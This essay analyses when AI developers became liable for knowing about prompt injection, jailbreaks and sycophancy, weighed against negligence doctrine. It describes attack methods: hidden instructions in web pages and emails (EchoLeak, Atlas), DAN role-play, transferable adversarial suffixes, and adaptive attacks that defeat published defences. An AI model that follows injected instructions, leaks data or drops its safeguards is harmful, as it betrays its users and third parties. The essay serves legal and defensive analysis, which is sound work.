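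The public learned of the problem in September 2022. *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), an academic paper submitted on the 5th, presented Preamble's findings. About a week later Riley Goodside, a data researcher, posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3 abandoned a translation to follow instructions in the text it was supposed to translate. On 12 September the software developer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He hoped that OpenAI might one day accept instructions and data separately, as a database does. By April 2023 he had added a note calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how current models are built.

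Strangers replicated the attack on a live product within days, and few hazards are confirmed so quickly. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) describes how hundreds of people tried the trick on a bot that promoted remote work, and how its owners shut it down. Willison told Ars Technica that the damage from such attacks varied, and that an attack probably did not matter if only the person using the tool saw the output. In the terms of the Hand test, the probability of harm (P) was already high in September 2022, but the loss (L) was mostly embarrassment.

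L grew when developers connected models to other people's text and to tools. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, first posted in February 2023. They showed that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, could follow instructions on a web page that were invisible to the human reader. They also described attacks on assistants that read and send email, including one in which each infected assistant mails the instructions to others. They compared processing untrusted text to running untrusted code, and wrote that effective mitigations were "currently lacking".

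Later in 2023, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. The NCSC suggested the same year that it might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By the end of 2023, few specialists would have doubted that the attack existed, so that is a reasonable date for when it became accepted knowledge, at least among the companies that build the models.

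### Whether the private report starts the clock

OpenAI had Preamble's examples four months before they became public, so it appears to have had actual knowledge. Preamble also has OpenAI's reply, the kind of evidence that was missing in the English case about vibrating tools.

The report cannot set the date from which anyone but OpenAI should have known of the attack, because it was an email to OpenAI that others could not have found however diligent they were. OpenAI's competitors and customers could only have learned of the attack in September.

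Even for OpenAI, the date should probably fall a little after 3 May. Security teams get many reports that turn out to be mistaken, and a confirmation of receipt proves only that the email arrived. A fair rule would give the company time to try the examples. Testing a text prompt takes hours, or perhaps days if the right person is away. OpenAI would then have known only that its customers' products could go off task, at a time when few of those products could do much damage.

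Ignoring private reports altogether would reward secrecy. Researchers usually tell the company first so that it can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. If those reports didn't count as knowledge, a firm could ask the researchers to stay silent, do nothing, and then argue that the flaw was not publicly known. But counting them would put careful firms at a disadvantage, as with thorough testing, because a firm that assigns staff to read security reports would be treated as knowing about flaws earlier than one that ignores them. The duty in *Borel* to test and keep up with research suggests treating a firm that made itself hard to reach as if it had read the reports people tried to send.

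Private reports are also hard to prove, because most stay private and a plaintiff would have to obtain them in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Preamble's history is available because its researcher Jonathan Cefalu chose to publish it. In a comment on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog (2022), he said he was doing so because the attack was in the news and people had begun to use it.

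### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that they could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails, files and chats. The attack, which they called EchoLeak, began with an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the victim later asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, Copilot would retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass private information to the attacker, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything.

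The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows that the flaw's official number, CVE-2025-32711, was reserved on 9 April. Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack, found no sign that anyone had used it against real victims.

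Microsoft could not have claimed in January 2025 that it didn't know about prompt injection, because Copilot already had a filter meant to catch it. The attack got past that filter and several other protections by a route Microsoft may not have known about. The judges in *Roe* accepted a similar excuse about invisible cracks.

Microsoft would have had more trouble with that argument. Two years earlier, Greshake and colleagues had warned about assistants that read email. When the news broke, Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He argued that a system is vulnerable whenever it has access to private data, takes in an attacker's text and has some way of sending data out. That general danger was foreseeable long before Aim Labs contacted Microsoft.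 Only the details were new, and it seems wrong to treat a developer as having had no warning each time an attack is reworded.

The date of the private report does show when Microsoft learned the details, which raises the question of how long it then had to act. Microsoft took about four months. The knitting companies got two years, but they had to fit thousands of workers with ear protectors, whereas Microsoft could change its own servers. If a criminal had used the same route in March 2025, a plaintiff could have argued that Microsoft should have switched off the vulnerable feature until the fix was ready.

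### What the defences achieve

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) became a common benchmark for defences. It puts an AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools, into a simulated office, chat service, bank and travel agency. It has 97 tasks that a user might set, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. The researchers paired these with goals an attacker might have, which gave 629 security tests. After each run, software inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did what the user or the attacker wanted. The researchers avoided using another language model as judge because the injected text might fool it too.

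With no added defence, an attack that used the correct names of both the user and the model succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 47.7% of the tests. The most effective defence was simple, and it cut that rate to 7.5%. Before reading any outside text, the agent picks the tools that the task requires and loses access to the rest. The woman in the example asked for a summary, so her assistant would keep the tool for reading email but lose the one for sending it, and could not send anything even if it followed the hidden instruction.

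Limiting an agent to the tools it expects to need doesn't prevent an attack when those tools are enough to carry it out, as they were in 17% of the tests. This defense also fails when the agent cannot tell in advance which tools it will need.

Another defence in the same tests repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text. Debenedetti and colleagues thought it reasonable against their own attack but doubted that it would hold up against an attacker who adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, tuning their methods to each defence and revising them after every failure. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For the defence that repeats the request,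 the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from as low as 1% with the standard attacks to above 95% with the adaptive ones.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, so these figures do not estimate how often an ordinary criminal would get through. But they do undermine any developer's reliance on a low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks. Like the 1945 shipyard survey in *Borel*, such a test is reassuring mainly because it was unlikely to find the harm. Since the researchers included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, those three companies could hardly claim to be unaware of the results after October 2025.

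### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions and to limit the consequences. In April 2023, Willison proposed separating the part of a system that acts from the part that reads untrusted text. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed the idea into a system called CaMeL, which they published in 2025. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the system broke with two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

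*CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, gives a clear account of how CaMeL works:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan asks for, such as a date or an address. It has no tools and cannot give orders to the first model.
3. Ordinary software runs the plan and labels every piece of information with its source and with who is allowed to read it.
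4. Before each use of a tool, fixed rules check those labels and allow or refuse the action.

In the email example, the plan has steps for fetching and summarising the unread messages but none for forwarding anything, and the hidden sentence cannot add one. If the woman had asked the assistant to send a report to an address given in one of the emails, sending would be part of the plan, and an attacker could try to swap in a different address. The labels record that this address came from a stranger's message and that the stranger isn't allowed to read the report, so the software can refuse to send it.

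*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while agents did comparably well at their tasks. But other measurements show that strict rules of this kind can reduce the rate at which agents complete AgentDojo's tasks by up to 30%. Someone must also make sure the rules are right for every tool. And separation does not protect the content of an answer. Debenedetti and colleagues gave the example of a hotel listing with hidden text saying to always choose that hotel. The agent stays within its permissions, but the user still gets a bad recommendation.

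Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proposed several more designs in June 2025. In the abstract, which Willison quotes, they acknowledge that the designs deliberately stop agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". That is a real drawback for companies whose main selling point is an agent that can do anything.

### Results from 2026

The lowest attack success rates come from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually cannot.

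A 0.5% success rate matters because attackers can send many emails at little cost. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but P in the Hand test has to cover all the attempts attackers are likely to make, not just a single message.

Other tests gave worse results. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), attackers succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs according to a language model acting as judge, and 15.4% according to automatic checks. It concluded that newer or more capable models are not consistently safer. OpenAI's GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, its successor GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. These figures support the point about capability better than the point about age, since GPT-5.4 did much better than the older GPT-5. *INFUSE*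 warns against treating the 3.2% score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as evidence of robustness, because a spending limit cut those runs short.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated, so a developer cannot prove that it took care by counting the attacks it trained against.

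Testing agents for prompt injection is becoming customary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a public contest in indirect prompt injection that has run repeatedly since late 2025. The security firm Gray Swan built it with British and American government institutes, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer that released an agent in late 2026 without any comparable test would be doing less than its competitors, and a plaintiff could use that against it.

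### "Unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"

In December 2025, a government agency and a leading developer both said publicly that a complete fix might never come. In a post for the NCSC on 8 December, David C wrote that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be mitigated as thoroughly as SQL injection, because the models have no built-in boundary to enforce. He preferred to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider can trick into misusing the access it has been given. He also warned buyers to be wary of any product whose seller claims it can stop the attack.

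Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI had trained a model to search for attacks on the agent and was training the agent against the attacks it found. In one of them, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent had read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI expected this cycle to keep making attacks harder and more expensive.

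The comparison with scams is only partly apt because, unlike a human victim, the agent was designed by OpenAI, which also chose which accounts the agent could reach.

In court, the OpenAI statement would help both sides. Plaintiffs could use it to rule out any later claim of ignorance, and defendants could use it to argue that no developer could have built a perfectly safe agent. But a design-defect claim requires only a reasonable alternative design, and the tests of limited tools and of CaMeL are evidence that such designs exist.

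Prompt injection is well known, but little harm from it has been recorded so far. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classified the news about AI browsers as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because nobody had reported a specific injury. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection by August 2026. In *Roe*, by contrast, the injuries came before the knowledge. The first person to suffer a serious loss from prompt injection will be able to show that developers had been reading about it for years.

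### What care can require

The Hand test can require an imperfect safeguard, so the lack of a complete cure does not excuse a developer from using partial ones.

Limiting permissions has the best evidence behind it. David C passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and another developer: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email should have no more power over the account than the stranger does. Such a rule is easy to write, and its main drawback is lost convenience, because the assistant can no longer answer strangers unsupervised. Firms that deploy someone else's model can also limit permissions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL works as a layer around the model and needs no access to its internals.

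Confirmation steps make an agent less convenient. Atlas asks the user before it completes a purchase or sends an email. Fortune (2025) reported that Atlas also launched in October 2025 with a mode in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and another that requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites. A confirmation only helps if the user reads it, and people who have approved many harmless requests may not look closely at the next one. Confirmations also don't protect against misleading summaries, which the agent can produce without approval. Still, by the end of 2025 a major developer was using these measures and a national agency was recommending strict limits on what agents could do. A company that let an assistant read strangers' email and send messages without any check would have struggled to find an expert to defend that decision.

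Warnings cost less than either, and under *Borel* the duty to warn does not depend on having a fix. OpenAI advises users to avoid broad requests, such as asking the agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed. The advice is sound, but following it means giving up the kind of use that makes agents attractive. A warning to users also does not protect the friends and clients whose emails are in the inbox, because they never saw it. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, asks who should pay when a prompt injection that the user could not have foreseen causes financial harm to a third party. Public warnings make it harder for a business user to claim that it could not have foreseen the attack, which shifts some of the blame from the developer to the business.

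Sometimes a careful developer would delay a product or not release it at all. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains, David C writes, "it may not be a good use case" for a language model. Developers may reply with Mr Justice Mustill's point that employers were not liable while their whole industry regarded a risk as inescapable. But that point covers only the risk that a model can be fooled, because whoever connects the model to other systems decides what it can reach. A developer could release an assistant that summarises email and hold back the version that makes payments until that version had better controls. A court could find the developer negligent for releasing both at once.

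The date may also differ between the companies that build models and the businesses that use them. In a December 2025 post, David C wrote that even experienced web developers did not understand prompt injection well. A small firm that added a chatbot to its website in 2024 could cite the post in its defence, but OpenAI or Microsoft could not. The post is a little like the 1963 noise booklet, since both came from a government body and were written for the people who needed to act, but it has no equivalent of the 85-decibel threshold. Sellers of agents are already telling business customers that the customers remain responsible when agents fail. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026), Mick McNeil, the head of Deliverance AI, says that no vendor could honestly promise to catch every injection. He has an obvious interest in leaving responsibility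 with the banks, but he is right about the promise, and a vendor that made it could face a claim for misleading its customers.

Prompt injection mostly threatens money and private information, and those losses are harder to sue over in negligence than bodily injury. A regulator may therefore bring the first important case, as the FTC did over SQL injection.

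## Jailbreaks: from user tricks to tested safeguards

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in a prompt injection it is usually a stranger. Developers can therefore blame the person who typed the request, a defence they lack in the email cases.

### From role-play to research

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing prompts that got round its refusals. In the best known, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), users told the model to play a character who ignored the usual rules. Anyone with an account could paste in such a prompt and see whether it worked, so users replicated the first reports almost at once.

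*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes how developers responded to jailbreaks by updating their models. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor. In April Anthropic described a new version of its model Claude as less susceptible to attack. Both companies were by then advertising progress against jailbreaks, so neither could later claim to be unaware of them.

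Wei and colleagues then tested that progress. They took 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also had GPT-4 generate several hundred more and kept 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. Their new attacks succeeded on all 32 red-teaming requests and on more than 96% of the requests overall. They counted an attack as a success if the model gave an answer on the forbidden topic, whether or not it was correct, so the figures overstate how much the answers would have helped a criminal. But the developers had used examples like those 32 in their safety work and still missed ways round the refusals.

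### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, one of which is a conflict between goals. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals are usually compatible. A jailbreak makes them conflict by surrounding a harmful request with harmless-looking instructions that the model has learned to obey. DAN works largely this way.

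The other cause is that refusal training covers far fewer languages, formats and styles than the model learns from. If a harmful request comes in a form that the refusal examples didn't cover, the model may understand it well enough to answer without treating it as something to refuse.

Wei and colleagues supported both explanations by building attacks from them and showing that some of the attacks stopped working when they changed the feature thought to matter. The explanations remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them prominent but says researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for the gap in coverage, from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

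Wei and colleagues also argued that jailbreaks may be inherent in how developers train models, and that larger models would not solve the problem. A larger model can do more, so its refusal training must cover more kinds of requests. They concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simple filter will miss a request that only the model can understand. After July 2023, a leading developer would have had difficulty defending the treatment of each jailbreak as an isolated bug.

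### Attacks that worked on several companies' models

Until then, people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand. Later that month, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that software could find them automatically. The researchers ran their search on small models that anyone can download, then tried the results on commercial models whose inner workings they could not see. The attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% against Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% against Claude.

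The low figure for Claude is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it seems. One of the small models was trained on ChatGPT's output, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain why the attacks transferred so well to OpenAI's models.

Jailbreaks became a problem for the whole industry because they transferred between models. A company that kept its own model secret could still be exposed to an attack developed on another company's model, so it could not dismiss a published jailbreak as a peculiarity of a rival's product. Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, so all four had actual knowledge. Because the attacks were confirmed on several companies' systems, the end of July 2023 is a reasonable date for accepted knowledge among developers of large models.

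The same researchers were pessimistic about a remedy. Image-recognition systems had been vulnerable to similar attacks for years, and engineers almost never used the best defences because they were slow, made the systems less accurate and stopped only a narrow range of attacks. A plaintiff injured in late 2023 could easily have proved that the developer knew about jailbreaks, but would have found it much harder to name a precaution that worked.

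### Measuring the effort

If every model can be jailbroken, testing only whether a jailbreak is possible cannot distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Makers of safes face the same problem, and they rate each safe by how many minutes it will withstand an expert with tools.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has begun to measure jailbreaks in a similar way. It concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers had found one in every system they examined, but the effort they needed had changed. For requests about biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to break one leading system, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

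These times come from two systems and a few experts, and a novice would probably take far longer. The institute also chose biology, one of the best-defended subjects. It found that basic jailbreaks anyone could look up still worked on other recent systems, and that the same model was often much easier to break on other subjects.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributed differences in robustness mainly to how much effort and money companies put into their defences. A plaintiff could use that finding to argue that weak safeguards were the developer's choice.

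Expert hours are difficult to compare between laboratories because they depend on who the experts are. A shared benchmark avoids that problem. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has built one for jailbreaks. Its *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* says that organisations can use the benchmark to set targets, add safeguards and check whether they worked. If the benchmark's attacks stayed the same, a good score would be only modest evidence of care, for the reason Nasr and colleagues gave about defences tuned to old attacks.

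### Anthropic's classifiers

The best-documented precaution is a set of filters that Anthropic built around Claude. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with written rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping someone produce restricted chemicals in larger quantities. A language model then wrote thousands of allowed and forbidden examples, and the researchers varied them by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. They used the examples to train two classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

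Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model guarded by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but a software error had let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier flagged the answer. A developer with a good classifier can therefore still be careless in installing it.

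The prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so the researchers trained a more practical version and tested it automatically. Anthropic reports that the classifiers reduced the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and increased the computation needed to answer by 23.7%. The prototype's 3,000 hours of testing don't count as testing of this version, because participants had attacked a stricter system. Anthropic later reported that someone found a universal jailbreak in a public challenge.

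Even so, after January 2025 a developer could no longer say that nobody knew of a workable defence. Filters had existed for years, but now there were published figures for how well a strong one worked and how much extra computing it needed. Under the Hand test, the burden of a quarter more computing is heavy relative to the harm of a rude joke but light relative to the harm of help with a biological weapon.

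The computing needed to run these safeguards then fell quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported that testers had beaten the older design in two main ways: by scattering a harmful request among harmless material, and by getting the model to disguise its answer. Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This was harder to fool but took about 50% more computing. To reduce that, they added a lighter first check, which passes only suspicious conversations, about a tenth of the total, to the new classifier. They also added probes, which are tiny classifiers that read the guarded model's internal activity. A probe needs almost no extra computing because the model has already produced that activity. It may also help with the mismatch that Wei and colleagues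 warned about, since it draws on the model's own processing of the request.

| Design | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks found | Running cost (single classifier = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 18.7 | Four, after 27 hours on average | About 67 |
| Single classifier reading both | 8.8 | One, after 100 hours | 100 |
| Cheap check first | 8.8 | None by paid testers, some by outside experts | About 19 |
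| With probes added | Fewest of the four | None in over 1,700 hours | Under 2.5 |

The evidence that costs fell is stronger than the evidence that security improved. Testers found only two serious weaknesses in the single classifier. If it were no better than the older design, we would expect about four in the same number of attempts, so luck could explain the difference. The outside experts who broke the third design used automated tools and worked hard at it, which suggests that the paid testers' results somewhat overstate the system's security. In a trial on real traffic, the final version flagged 0.05% of requests.

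Cunningham and colleagues also measured how much a jailbreak damages the model's answers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks that got past the older classifiers. An attacker who gets an answer may therefore get a poor one, though the researchers expected attackers to find methods that do less damage.

In June 2026, Willison asked whether Anthropic had ever dealt with the kind of attack that Zou and colleagues published, and pointed to the classifiers as the likely solution. Sharma and colleagues had written that checking the model's answers stops many common universal jailbreaks, including that one. If the classifiers did solve the problem, about 18 months passed between accepted knowledge of it and a published, tested precaution.

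### Outside tests in 2026

Anthropic tested its own product, so outsiders' results deserve more weight, and they are less comforting. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reported that in the spring the institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked.

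OpenAI put much more effort into the next release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes using more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search for universal jailbreaks. The company trained the model to refuse, added classifiers that monitor its internal activity, scanned some conversations in real time and looked for suspicious patterns across many others. It said that the new safeguards on its flagship model blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as before, and admitted that they would sometimes interfere with harmless use. Without the added classifiers and monitoring, the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5.

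The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, British testers still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but the testers expected more work to turn up similar ones.

Under the Hand test, releasing the model anyway was not necessarily negligent, because OpenAI had several layers in place in case one failed. But if someone used a similar jailbreak a month later, OpenAI could not argue that the attack was unforeseeable, so it would have to defend its decision to accept the risk.

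### What became expected, and of whom

In September 2023, companies began publishing policies on how they will test their AI models for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers that had published such policies by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

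By then several leading companies had added real-time monitoring to refusal training, at least for biological misuse. A developer that released a comparably capable model in 2026 with refusal training alone would have done less than its main competitors, and a court could reasonably hold that against it. Much of that argument depends on the model's capability, so the duty should be lighter for a small model that can provide no more information about pathogens than a school textbook.

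There is little sign of a similar expectation for ordinary forbidden content, such as insults or explicit stories. The possible harm is smaller, and strict filters annoy many people with legitimate reasons to ask. The UK AI Security Institute found that safeguards were uneven even within serious categories, with some models answering certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. A court should therefore decide separately for each kind of misuse when the duty began.

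The published policies give courts only limited help with this. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute wrote that company frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. None of the measurements described above has produced an accepted minimum, such as the number of hours of expert attack a system must withstand.

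Developers could also do more to hear about jailbreaks. Most laboratories exclude them from the programmes through which outsiders report security flaws, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. As with private reports of prompt injection, a company that makes itself hard to reach should not be assigned a later date of knowledge as a result.

### Models that anyone can download

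Classifiers protect a model only when it runs on the developer's own computers. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can cheaply remove the refusal training from such open-weight models and switch off any separate monitor. The developer cannot fix weaknesses in these copies because it no longer controls them.

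Having fewer precautions available does not seem to reduce the care these developers owe. They know before release that some users will remove the safeguards, so a reasonable developer would judge the risk as if the safeguards were already gone. Before release, a developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data, which the institute considers promising but unproven, or withhold the weights of a model that would be too dangerous without safeguards.

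A court would also have to weigh the benefits of open models, which outsiders can inspect and adapt to their own needs. When the institute wrote its report, it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. The developer of a closed model might therefore argue that its classifiers only delay a harm that will soon be possible anyway. The institute answers that a delay gives others time to prepare, for instance by strengthening defences before the capability becomes widely available.

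### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A jailbreak seems to have led the US government to force two models off the market in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected security partners. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

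According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. Chow (2026) similarly wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards. A senior official quoted by Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gave a somewhat different reason, blaming the company's reaction when the government raised its concerns.

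Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), this followed a Commerce Department review of national security concerns.

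Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product, and that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but the British results support the point, since no system the institute tested would have passed. The request was also hard to classify. thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, summed up the jailbreak as "fix this code", and finding a flaw in order to repair it is much of the work of an attack.

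The order was an export control, so it did not decide whether Anthropic had been negligent. It shows that a regulator may act against a developer over a jailbreak before anyone has been hurt. The order did not define a threshold for such action, and Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The draft Anthropic published in July grades jailbreaks for hacking from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw then would have been serious, but one that reveals it today scores zero because every security scanner detects it. Time can therefore hurt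 or help a developer, because people learn about the jailbreak, which makes misuse more likely, but they may also learn to protect themselves against what it reveals.

### Blaming the user

When someone jailbreaks a model and commits a crime, the developer will say that the user caused the harm by ignoring the rules, deliberately defeating the safeguards and then choosing to hurt someone. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* connects this argument with the familiar claim that AI is only a tool, whose effects depend on who uses it. The tool comparison works better for a chatbot that supplies information than for an agent that carries out part of the crime.

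In tort law, a third party's wrongdoing does not usually excuse a defendant whose precautions were supposed to prevent it. A hotel that fits useless locks to its bedroom doors cannot escape liability by pointing out that the burglar was a criminal. Developers build safeguards because they expect attacks, and they say so in their own system cards, so it is hard to call the misuse unforeseeable.

A developer is not necessarily liable for every crime committed with a jailbroken model. Its safeguards only had to be reasonably good, and a court can judge that partly by how much effort it took to get past them. If a user copied a well-known jailbreak from a website and it worked in ten minutes, the misuse was easy to foresee and probably easy to prevent. The developer has a much better case if a team of experts spent a hundred hours inventing a new attack against a system with several layers of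 protection.

That case weakens once the experts publish their method. The court would then need to know when the developer learned of it and how quickly it responded. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, blocks them and tests again. Anthropic has promised to start working on a fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. A developer that received a working jailbreak for a dangerous subject and left it unfixed for months would struggle to blame the next person who used it.

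Developers can also dispute factual causation. If the user could have found the same information in a library, or obtained it from another model without a jailbreak, the crime might have happened anyway. Anthropic made essentially this point about Fable 5 when it showed that weaker models could find the same flaws. But the argument depends on what was available at the time of the crime, so it would not help the first company whose model could do something dangerous that no other tool could.

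The user can be liable as well as the developer, because courts can already hold two wrongdoers responsible for the same injury. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes criminal offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, together with strict liability for developers whose systems cause public harm. In practice, the victim will often sue the developer, because the user may be in prison or have no money.

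## Sycophancy: from research finding to lawsuits

In a case about prompt injection or a jailbreak, the developer can usually blame a criminal, but sycophancy can harm someone who is using the chatbot normally. The developer then has fewer people to blame, and its own knowledge of the problem matters more.

A plaintiff who says that a developer "knew about sycophancy" could mean that the developer knew its model flattered people, that it knew people were coming to depend on the model, or that it knew the model was dangerous to someone in a crisis. The evidence of flattery is several years older than most of the evidence of dependence or danger, but the lawsuits tend not to distinguish among the three.

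### How training rewards agreement

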